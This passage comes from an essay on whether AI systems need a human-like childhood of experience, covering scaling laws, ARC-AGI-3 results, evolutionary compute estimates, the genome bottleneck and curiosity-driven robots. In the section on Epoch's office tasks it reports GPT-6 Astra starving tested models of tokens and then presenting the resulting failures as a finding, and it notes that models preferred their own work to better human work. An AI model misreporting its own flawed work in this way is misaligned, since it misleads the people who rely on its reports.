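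They therefore add a third component to the two modes of observation and action, which they call System M, for meta-control. It monitors signals such as surprise, uncertainty, tiredness or the sight of a face, and uses them to direct attention, turn learning up or down, and switch between acting, watching and replaying memories. They propose that evolution has fixed this controller and that only the other two systems learn during a lifetime. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school, but argue that a fixed controller can still make use of teaching.

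They also argue that a bigger library would not help, because real life always contains cases that were not in the training data, and it keeps changing. A system that cannot adapt after its release will sooner or later meet something it was not prepared for. This argument supports lasting learning on the job, but not any particular number of years of experience beforehand.

Their own plan depends on running faster than real time. To find a good controller, they would simulate evolution, with each complete life of a learner counting as a single data point, and they expect to need millions of lives. A million lives of twenty years would take about 180 years even at the overall rate of AlphaStar's training, which was some 110,000 times real time. They suggest starting with simpler lives in simpler worlds, which would be much shorter. They consider fully autonomous learning of broad scope to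 be "probably decades away". Brains don't always keep to real time either. When a rat pauses in a maze, the cells that mark its recent positions fire again in sequence, usually much faster than when the rat was running.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose research on children's exploration Dupoux and colleagues cite, thinks the long human childhood evolved to resolve the conflict between exploring and using what one already knows. Children try unlikely ideas, most of which fail, while adults stick to what works. Children can explore this way because adults feed and protect them, so in her view care is part of how humans learn.

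A simulator can provide some of this protection, as AlphaStar could lose any number of games without harm. It is harder to replace the adult who notices what a child has misunderstood and immediately demonstrates the right thing. Children learn more readily from a demonstration when an adult signals that it is meant for them, and they take into account how reliable the adult has been. Chiang's digients depend on the same kind of attention. One of the robot firm's researchers once owned a copy of Jax and gave up after a year, when it was still using baby talk.

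### Byrnes's challenge

People often compare a teenager, who learns to drive in about thirty hours, with self-driving systems, which companies train on vast numbers of miles. The usual reply is that this is unfair because the teenager has already spent many years learning about roads, objects and other people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the reply and asks what would happen if the machine had those years too. He imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years in varied virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then gets thirty hours in a real car with very little instruction. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a human. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

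The challenge counts against a simple version of the view that the years must be lived. If Byrnes is right, a developer could give one of today's algorithms any number of years of experience and still not get an adult, because the algorithm would not learn from them what a child does. His evidence is indirect, though. Nobody has published the 18-year experiment, and companies may have neglected it for reasons other than that it would certainly fail.

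One such reason could be the size of the network. The computer in a current Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while a human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. The writer whom Byrnes was answering thinks that a network big enough to learn as people do would not fit on the car's computer. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns many Atari games from about two hours of play, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's present hardware. Two years of continuous driving is almost 600 times the teenager's thirty hours, though only a ninth of the teenager's life. He and Byrnes agree that some of the necessary ideas are still missing, and they disagree mostly about how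 new those ideas have to be.

### What speed leaves standing

The objection about speed removes the figure of twenty years from the view but leaves much of the rest intact. Simulated games can run at any speed, but physical processes and people can't be sped up in the same way. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials on patients, which can't be completed overnight however fast the machine that designed it. A machine would also have to wait to find out whether a pupil still remembers last term's lessons or whether a repair lasts through the winter.

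Running many copies of a program partly solves this problem. A thousand copies could each talk to a different person for a week, and the developer could then train one model on all the conversations, about nineteen years' worth. That is probably a better way to learn about people in general than knowing a few of them well. But no copy would have known anyone for longer than a week, and much adult judgement concerns consequences that appear late, such as what happens to a friendship after a broken promise, or to a family business when the children take it over. If advice takes five years to show its effect, a machine can learn that effect either by waiting five years or from the records of people who already have.

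## The view that recorded experience and computing power can replace a childhood

Supporters of the second view accept that people had to live through years of experience, but they deny that a machine must do the same. They argue that people write down and film so much of what they learn that a computer with enough power can learn it from those records.

### From the record to a competent machine

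The argument begins with the claim that recorded experience covers far more than one person can live through while growing up. Few people could run a bakery, nurse a dying parent and defend a client in court in their first twenty years, but people who have done each of these things have described them at length. A model trained on their accounts starts with what many people learned over their lives.

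Supporters of this view argue that predicting recorded experience forces a model to learn what produced it. For example, the corpus contains a great many sentences like "three coffees at 2.40 each came to", with different numbers, and the model cannot store them all. At about five bits a token, 15 trillion tokens contain 75 trillion bits, and a model with a trillion weights that stored four bits in each would have room for about a nineteenth of that. To predict the rest, it needs something shorter from which it can derive the text, such as multiplication in the coffee example. By the same reasoning, predicting what a widower says at a funeral takes some grasp of grief, or at least of how grieving people talk.

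The second possibility is the weak point of this step. Training reinforces any regularity that lowers the loss, whether or not it played a part in producing the text. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so things people seldom write down, such as how long to wait before speaking to an angry colleague, hardly affect it, however much they matter in life.

Still, prediction can teach something general. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated changing patterns on a grid, each governed by a different hidden rule, and trained a model to predict how they would continue. To do this well, the model had to work out the rule from the pattern so far. It then learned ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model without this earlier training. Training first on 160 million tokens of patterns even helped more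 than training first on ten times as much web text. The patterns contained no words, so the benefit cannot have come from facts or vocabulary.

On this view, a model with rich internal representations can then learn new tasks from a few examples. A child who sees one zebra and hears its name will recognise the next one, because she could already tell animals from their surroundings and horses from dogs. Similarly, a language model can often use a new notation after a single example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. This is called in-context learning, and proponents argue that it works so well because the model already learned most of what it needs during pretraining.

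A program learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft, a game of digging, building and making tools, without playing the real game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how the program learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of other people's play, then practised inside its own simulation. Mining diamonds takes thousands of decisions in a row. The program could learn most of what actions do even when only 100 of those hours included the players' key presses. But it found diamonds in only a small share of its games, and all the recordings came from the game it was learning.

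The last step is about cost. Every child has to learn to read from the beginning, whereas a developer trains a model once and copies the weights. If training costs F, and each use of the model costs c to run, then over n uses the cost per use is

c + F/n,

and the second part shrinks towards nothing as n grows. Fifteen trillion tokens spread over a billion conversations come to 15,000 tokens each, about 45 minutes of reading. This is why supporters of the view are not much troubled by how wastefully models learn. Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that models have become much better learners, accepts this part of the argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, he writes, but a model that needs to do so can still pay for itself over billions of sessions.

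Copying a trained model makes a skill cheap only if many people want that skill. A model that has learned to write contracts can do it for every law firm in the country. But knowing how one family likes its soup is useful only in that family's kitchen, so somebody must either pay the full cost of teaching the model or find a way for it to learn from very little data.

### Quick learners with a long past

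People often learn such things from very little, and a video-game experiment shows how much they rely on earlier experience when they do. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door. New players finished it in under two minutes. They assumed without being told that they controlled the human-looking figure, that ladders were for climbing and that the key would open the door.

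The researchers then made versions of the game in which these assumptions no longer helped. One replaced the meaningful objects with plain blocks of colour. Others added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces could bear weight, made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull sideways. Each change slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main visual cues at once, players took more than twenty minutes, explored almost at random and often resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

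A program that learned by trial and error, with a built-in reward for curiosity, showed a different pattern on a smaller version of the game. It learned about as fast when the meanings of objects were hidden as when they were visible, because it had no prior knowledge that keys open doors. It learned more slowly only when similar things no longer looked similar.

Comparing a new player's two minutes with the hours such a program needs is unfair, because the player already has a lifetime of experience. But the experiment does not show that a program would have to gain that experience first-hand. Many books mention that keys open doors, for example, and a model can learn this from them. The tenfold slowdown also understates the value of earlier experience, because even in the hardest version players could still see, find their way around and expect objects to stay where they were.

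### How close current systems come to an adult

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of games that tests whether a trained model can match people in an unfamiliar world. Its 135 small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The games rely only on basic assumptions about objects and space that people share from early childhood, so knowing about keys and ladders helps little.

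The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The reference for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. On each level the model scores

(person's actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, so a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 per cent. Only actions count, and the model may think for as long as it likes between them. The score therefore measures how much contact with a new world a learner needs, which makes it unusually relevant to the dispute about experience. People with no preparation solved every game. The best model in March scored 0.37 per cent.

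Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and recorded what had happened in its own shorthand. In November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72.

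These results depend heavily on how a model keeps its memory during a game. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the test software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but 62.7 per cent when the model could carry forward only its own written notes. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100 per cent in November also required a special adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026), while Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Even the lower scores are far above any model's score in March, and they are good evidence that a system trained mostly on records can learn something new from little interaction.

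Performance is much less even across the whole range of adult abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine out of ten for general knowledge, seven for reasoning about new problems, and only four each for vision, working memory and accurate recall. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 had, despite two years of rapid progress in other abilities. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed scores for only these two models.

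Adding up the marks also lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root, prevents this, but it would give both models zero because each has at least one mark of zero. That is too low for a system that can pass law exams, although the simple sum gives too much credit to a system that, as an employee, would remember nothing from the day before.

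Office work shows the same unevenness. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have sent every task back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

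In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

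Studies of paid work support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best system did work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5 per cent of them when the index launched and on 16.1 per cent by the time of Claude Fable 5. In a test built from weeks of office emails, transcripts and files, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3 per cent of tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models miss whole files, while stronger ones miss details that emerge only from combining several sources.

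These standards are higher than adult level. An ordinary educated adult would fail many of Epoch's tasks, and hardly anyone could do architecture, animation and audio production well enough to sell all three. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI when compared with human experts on intellectual work that can be done at a computer, though it finds areas where the model remains well behind people. The missing memory is still the more telling difference from an ordinary adult. A new employee soon stops needing the same corrections to a chart, but a model with fixed weights can use past corrections only if somebody saves them where it can read them.

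### A course for every skill

In June 2026 Patel argued that models are poor learners even after pretraining. Some people defend the use of trillions of tokens in pretraining as a way of catching up with evolution. Patel replied that this cannot explain why models need so much data for each further skill, when an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

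His office example comes from the job advertisements of Mercor and Surge, which supply AI developers with training data. The companies recruit specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and management consultants to produce model market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. A model in reinforcement learning may attempt each textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student may try it once or twice. He asks readers to imagine needing decades of courses and millions of exercises to learn to tidy up a Word file.

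The obvious reply is that models can learn in context. A current model can follow a firm's formatting rules after reading them once, and GPT-6 Astra worked out games it had never seen in fewer moves than most people. Developers also buy as much expert data as is profitable, which may be far more than a model needs. If millions of customers want tidy documents, a developer will buy another thousand examples to reduce errors slightly. A business with only one customer for the same skill would have to find out how few examples are enough.

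But the reply does not remove the objection. A model loses what it picks up from its prompt when the session ends, and Epoch's graphic-design task shows that good examples do not always convey the judgement behind them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are also less decisive than they look. Models went from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in six months, and once a type of puzzle is public, developers can generate similar games for practice. A high score on new games does not show how many similar ones a model has practised on.

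Recent robotics results count against Patel's argument. He pointed out that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still could not do complex, open-ended tasks. In November Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do. The company's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes it unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. In a simulation with a two-armed robot, it also beat most systems built for the purpose. Skills learned elsewhere evidently carry over to some physical tasks, though unscrewing a cap is much simpler than clearing up a stranger's kitchen.

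Patel's other main example is driving. He puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a driver, more than 300,000 times the teenager's distance. Tesla's cars have driven about 10 billion miles under their customers' supervision, almost 17 million times the teenager's distance. He argues that counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier life as training would still leave at least a thousand- to ten-thousandfold gap. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's fleet has driven for about 3,600 times as long, which agrees with his estimate, but Waymo's has driven for only about 70 times as long. Adding the billions of miles that Waymo's software has driven in simulation would raise its ratio to at least several hundred.

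Even these ratios probably exaggerate how much data learning to drive requires. A fleet keeps collecting miles, most of them uneventful, long after its software can drive, and both companies want fewer accidents than a newly licensed teenager has. The small networks that fit on a car's computer also need more data than large ones to reach the same level, so driving is weak evidence of how much data a very large model would need.

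### What a larger model would save

Some supporters of the second view expect size to close the rest of the gap in data as well. Patel sets out their reasoning: the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and the leading models perhaps five trillion weights, so a model with ten or a hundred times as many weights might learn from as little data as a person does. There is a formula with which to test this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss closely followed

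L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because no one can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when shifting a little computation from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

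a · A/Nᵃ = b · B/Dᵇ.

A model that meets this condition is called compute-optimal. Its size penalty is b/a times its data penalty, so the two together come to (1 + b/a) · B/Dᵇ. Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the model can afford a larger data penalty without any rise in the total loss. It needs only D′ tokens, where

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) · B/Dᵇ, and therefore D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

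Hoffmann and colleagues published values of 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, which give an 8.5-fold saving. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in that fit and corrected the values to about 0.348 and 0.366, which give a 7.1-fold saving; Patel puts it at roughly tenfold. With either set of values, even an infinitely large model would need at least a ninth of the data. Going from five trillion weights to a hundred trillion would cut the requirement only four- to fivefold.

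Even with the full saving on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the infinite model would need more than 6,000 times as many tokens as an adult has heard and read. If it were trained on only the adult's 270 million tokens, its loss would be about 3.5 on either set of constants, compared with about 1.9 for a compute-optimal model trained on all 15 trillion. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right token would be 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the compute-optimal model.

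The result depends on a formula used far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the same curve holds at a hundred trillion weights or at infinity. The experiments also covered only one broad family of networks, trained on each text no more than once. A different architecture, or a training method that extracted more from each page, would have different constants and perhaps a different formula.

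The saving is larger for a model trained on more text than is optimal for its size. Many models are trained this way because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio of the size penalty to the data penalty is several times what it would be at the optimum. An infinitely large model could match its loss with 55 times less text using the original constants, or 166 times less using the corrected ones. But it would still need more than 300 times as much text as the adult has heard and read.

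None of this defeats the second view in its main form, which allows a machine to use data inefficiently as long as the record is large enough and the cost is shared. Nor does the formula cover how many examples a trained model needs to learn its next skill, which is the basis of Patel's objection. The formula does count against the hope that making models larger will let them learn from as little text as a child does. If it is even roughly right, the number of connections in a brain explains only a small part of how people learn language from so few words.

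## The view that evolution did most of the learning

Children may be able to learn language from so few words because of what they are born with. On this view, natural selection shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and childhood only completes its development. Twenty years is therefore the wrong measure of the experience behind an adult's competence, because it leaves out what happened to the child's ancestors.

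The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues from animals that have had almost no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Selection favours such skills because an animal that functions almost fully at birth will tend to outbreed one that needs a month of practice to do the same. Learning is useful where the world changes too fast for selection to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

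Skills are often partly inherited and partly learned. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things at first sight, but they must still learn to recognize individuals. Zador suspects that language is similar, and that inborn circuits let a child quickly learn the words and grammar of a particular language.

Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution adjusts the genome over generations, and the only feedback is how many offspring an animal leaves. In the inner loop, each animal learns during its own life. An artificial network starts with random weights, so its training has to accomplish what both loops do for an animal. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for that training as supervised learning. If he is right, it is unfair to compare a model's reading with a child's, because the model also has to learn from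 its data what the child inherited through evolution.

Zador also concluded that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. At the time, neural networks could not come close to a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in both, and their designers did not copy the wiring of a brain, so his conclusion now looks too strong.

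### How much computation evolution used

For the evolution-based estimate in her forecast of transformative AI, Cotra counted the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, including those of animals that left no descendants. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that about 10²¹ of these "ancestors" were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median for the total was about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If neurons are 600 million years old, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, the sum is

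5 × 10³ FLOP per second × 10²¹ animals × 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The figure of 5,000 operations a second comes from working backwards from her total. It is plausible for a worm with about 7,000 synapses, because it amounts to a little less than one operation per synapse per second.

The result is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ times the computation one brain does in twenty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 10¹⁵ times the computation in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra gave this estimate a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast, twice the weight she gave the lifetime estimate.

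Evolution may not have had enough energy for so much computation. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation all the sunlight the earth has received could have powered. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body. Both are upper limits, since most sunlight never fed an animal. Still, the lower limit is only a factor of five below Cotra's figure.

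How evolution used its computation could matter much more. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so evolution can pass on only changes to the genome. Another version of his essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, compares this with splitting the available computation among millions of tiny training runs, when the best way known to get capable AI is to train one large model. An engineer can also calculate how to change every weight to reduce an error, whereas evolution had to wait for useful mutations.

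But the estimate may also be too low. It covers only animal nervous systems, and a developer repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to quantify it but made little progress. Evolution may also have been lucky. If it produces intelligent life on only one planet in a million, a developer should expect a search a million times longer, and people would still find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded.

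The 10⁴¹ estimate is of little use to a developer who does not copy evolution's method. GPT-5 reached adult level in mathematics and in reading and writing with vastly less computation. The estimate also measures how much computation evolution used, not how much information a child inherits from it. That information could be small even if finding it took a great deal of computation, just as a six-digit safe code can take a million tries to guess.

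### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome limits how much a child can inherit through it. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the total is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each base pair. It also notes that only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins. At two bits per base pair, that is between 7.5 and 15 megabytes. Some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes are active, but much of the coding and regulatory DNA has nothing to do with the brain.

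A list of the strengths of 150 trillion synapses, at four bits each, would take up 75 terabytes, 100,000 times the size of the genome. The list would also have to record which neurons each synapse connects. Zador calculates that picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so even 10¹⁴ connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A nematode's genome could hold the same kind of list, which would need only about 7 kilobytes for the worm's 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Worms of one inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

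Evolution therefore can't have given a newborn the equivalent of a trained model's weights. In the essay, Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, but that the equivalent of training the weights still happens within each lifetime. This rules out the simplest version of the view, in which evolution is pretraining and childhood is a little extra training at the end.

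A more careful version of the view is still plausible, because a short rule can determine a very large structure. For example, "connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. Real brains also seem to have repeated structure, and many neuroscientists have suspected that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. A genome could hold the plan for that circuit, the rules by which its synapses change, and instructions for where to put the copies.

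Zador thinks the genome's limited space may even help. Only compact rules can pass through what he calls the genomic bottleneck, and compact rules are more likely to work in new situations than a detailed record of old ones. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so biology did not force the human genome to stay so small. That fits his idea, though most of the lungfish's DNA, like most of ours, presumably has no use.

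The genome's 750 megabytes is six times Landauer's estimate of what an adult holds in long-term memory. Nobody knows how much of the genome affects learning, so counting bits cannot settle whether evolution or childhood contributed more.

### Rewards that evolution could write down

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs Convergent Research, thinks the most valuable part of our evolutionary inheritance is a set of goals for learning. Developers usually give a network one simple goal, such as predicting the next token. In an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he described a hunch that evolution gave different parts of the brain many goals, which switch on at different stages of development. For example, a baby might find eye contact rewarding before it has any use for words, and so attend to the people who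 will teach it to speak.

Such goals take up very little space. Patel observed that a reward function in a computer program may be a single line, so evolution might have needed about a thousand lines. At 80 characters a line, that is 80 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the genome.

Evolution could not foresee what a modern child would need to care about. Marblestone's answer to this problem, which he takes from Byrnes, is that the brain has one part that learns and another that steers. In his example, a simple inborn visual circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body and triggers a flinch. Another part of the brain, such as the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the cortex just before. In someone who knows about spiders, that activity includes the idea of a spider, which the word "spider" also brings to mind. From then on, hearing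 "there's a spider on your back" is enough to cause alarm, though the genome contains nothing about the word. In the same way, an inborn sense of shame could become attached to the disapproval of a teacher or an employer.

Surveys of cell types in the mouse brain have found many more specialised types in the older regions that would do the steering than in the cortex, which seems to use much the same types throughout. This is some evidence for the view, because it is what one would expect if the genome wired many specific reactions into the older regions and a general learner into the cortex. But a count of cell types does not show what the cells do, and the older regions also do much else, including controlling hunger and body temperature.

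Byrnes accepts the mechanism but doubts that rewards explain much of the difference in ability between people and machines. He agrees that people can do things language models can't, such as starting and growing an innovative company, but he doesn't attribute this to human reward functions. He thinks a fairly simple reward would be enough for a machine far more capable than any person. This fits his argument that no known algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does. If Marblestone is right, developers could make today's algorithms learn from much less data by giving them better goals, but if Byrnes is right, they would still need a better algorithm.

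### A chimpanzee in the family

In 1931 the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began an experiment to test how a human upbringing would affect an animal with a different genetic inheritance. They took a seven-month-old chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they dressed, fed and played with the two in the same way, and tested them regularly.

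Gua was stronger and more agile than Donald, and for a time she responded to more spoken requests. But she never learned to say a word, and Donald eventually understood more speech than she did. He also picked up some of her habits, including the bark she made when she saw food.

The experiment involved one chimpanzee and ended when she was still very young. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is also poorly suited to speech, so her silence is weaker evidence about her mind than her slower progress in understanding. Still, no upbringing has ever given a chimpanzee the language of an ordinary five-year-old, so we can conclude that human experience is not enough without something like a human endowment. The Kelloggs' study can't show which part of that endowment Gua lacked. She may have differed from Donald in what she found rewarding, how her brain was wired and how it learned.

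### Robots with inborn curiosity

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) changed one part of a simulated robot's endowment and kept the rest the same. The study came from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology and was published in Science Advances in July 2026. The robot resembled a truck crane, with two driven wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a camera of only 16 by 16 pixels. In each attempt it heard a command such as "push left magenta dumbbell" and had 30 steps to carry it out. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one, a second voice named what it had done.

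Six actions, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The researchers taught the robots 60 of them and used the other 120 to test whether they could understand new combinations of familiar words. For each attempted movement, the training signal was roughly

reward = r + η · D + α · H.

Here r is the reward for carrying out the command, and H measures how varied the robot's movements are. D, the curiosity term, measures how much the robot has to revise its picture of the situation after seeing, feeling or hearing what happened. The constants η and α set how much each term counts. If the robot touches a cone and the result is what it expected, D is close to zero, so the robot gains more from trying something whose outcome it can't yet predict.

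OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* reports that halfway through 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robots often ignored their instructions and knocked things over, though no task required it. By the end, they carried out 85.1 per cent of the untaught commands, compared with 41 per cent for robots without the curiosity term. The robots without it reached 80.8 per cent when trained for twice as long, so curiosity roughly halved the training needed but was not essential to the result.

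That is a good improvement from one term in a formula, and it supports Marblestone's claim that a very compact inheritance can speed up learning. But a factor of two does little to explain why models read tens of thousands of times as many words as people. Even the curious robots needed about a thousand rounds of training for each command they were taught. The variety of their experience mattered at least as much as their curiosity. When curious robots again learned a third of the possible commands, but in a smaller world with only 48, they could carry out just 29 per cent of the untaught ones.

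Tinker and colleagues tested one inborn reward. They did not try to model the other things a baby is born with, or the months of looking, moving and being cared for that come before its first words. Their study therefore does not show what a fuller set of inborn traits would do.

It is also uncertain whether children have this kind of curiosity. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, watched adults and children aged 8 to 12 explore a game similar to Minecraft. They compared the players' progress with three measures: the variety of situations they reached, the novelty of the events they observed, and their influence over the game. All three correlated with progress, but in children the correlation was weaker for novelty, the measure most like the robots' curiosity term, than for the other two. These correlations don't show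 which of the three the children were seeking.

### What a designer would have to supply

To build a machine that learns as a child does, a designer would have to supply a learning rule, a starting layout for the network, a set of rewards and a timetable for switching them on. Judging by the size of the human genome, all of this would fit on an old memory stick, but the hard part is working out what to specify.

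One way to give an AI what evolution learned is to copy it from animals. Nautilus, in an article that Zador's institution helped to pay for, reports that a student in his laboratory gave a small network part of a nematode's wiring diagram, and that it learned to swim much faster than a network without it. Nobody has a comparable diagram of a human brain, and the rules by which the brain's connections change could not be read from a diagram alone. Dupoux and colleagues propose searching by simulated evolution instead, which could need millions of simulated lives.

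Pretraining on recorded experience avoids both problems by replacing the inheritance with data. It also lets a developer start a new model from terabytes of weights that already contain the results of earlier training, whereas a child gets at most 750 megabytes from its parents' genes and none of what they learned at school. Those weights give the machine a great deal of knowledge that no newborn has, but they don't give it a newborn's way of learning, which still works decades later when the person starts a new job.

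## The view that human experience cannot be modelled by a computer

Some people argue that no computer could model a human being, even if its designer knew exactly what a child inherits and everything that happened to the child over twenty years. They support this with four claims that they often fail to distinguish: that human beings are too complex for mathematics to describe, that learning to behave like a person from examples would take impossibly long, that nobody can write a skill down as rules, and that a simulated mind is not a mind. The claims are independent, and their supporters partly contradict each other, since some accept that thinking is a kind of computation and others don't. The claims also rule out different things. For example, a simulated mind that understood and felt nothing might still do an adult's work perfectly well.

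### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They regard human intelligence as a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and hold that nobody can model such a system in a form that a computer could run. A complex system in their sense takes in energy and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts behave differently in different contexts, and the range of its possible states keeps changing. Two people talking form such a system, because each remark changes the context and what the speakers want from the conversation.

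On this view, faster computers would not help. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so no amount of computing will reproduce a system's behaviour without an adequate model of it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the core of the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process X is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories:

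lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X] as T grows without limit.

They borrow the physicist Ole Peters's example of a process that fails this condition. In each round of a bet, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps betting can expect to lose about 5 per cent a round in the long run, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After a hundred rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold because a few players have won enormous amounts, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about half a per cent of the original money.

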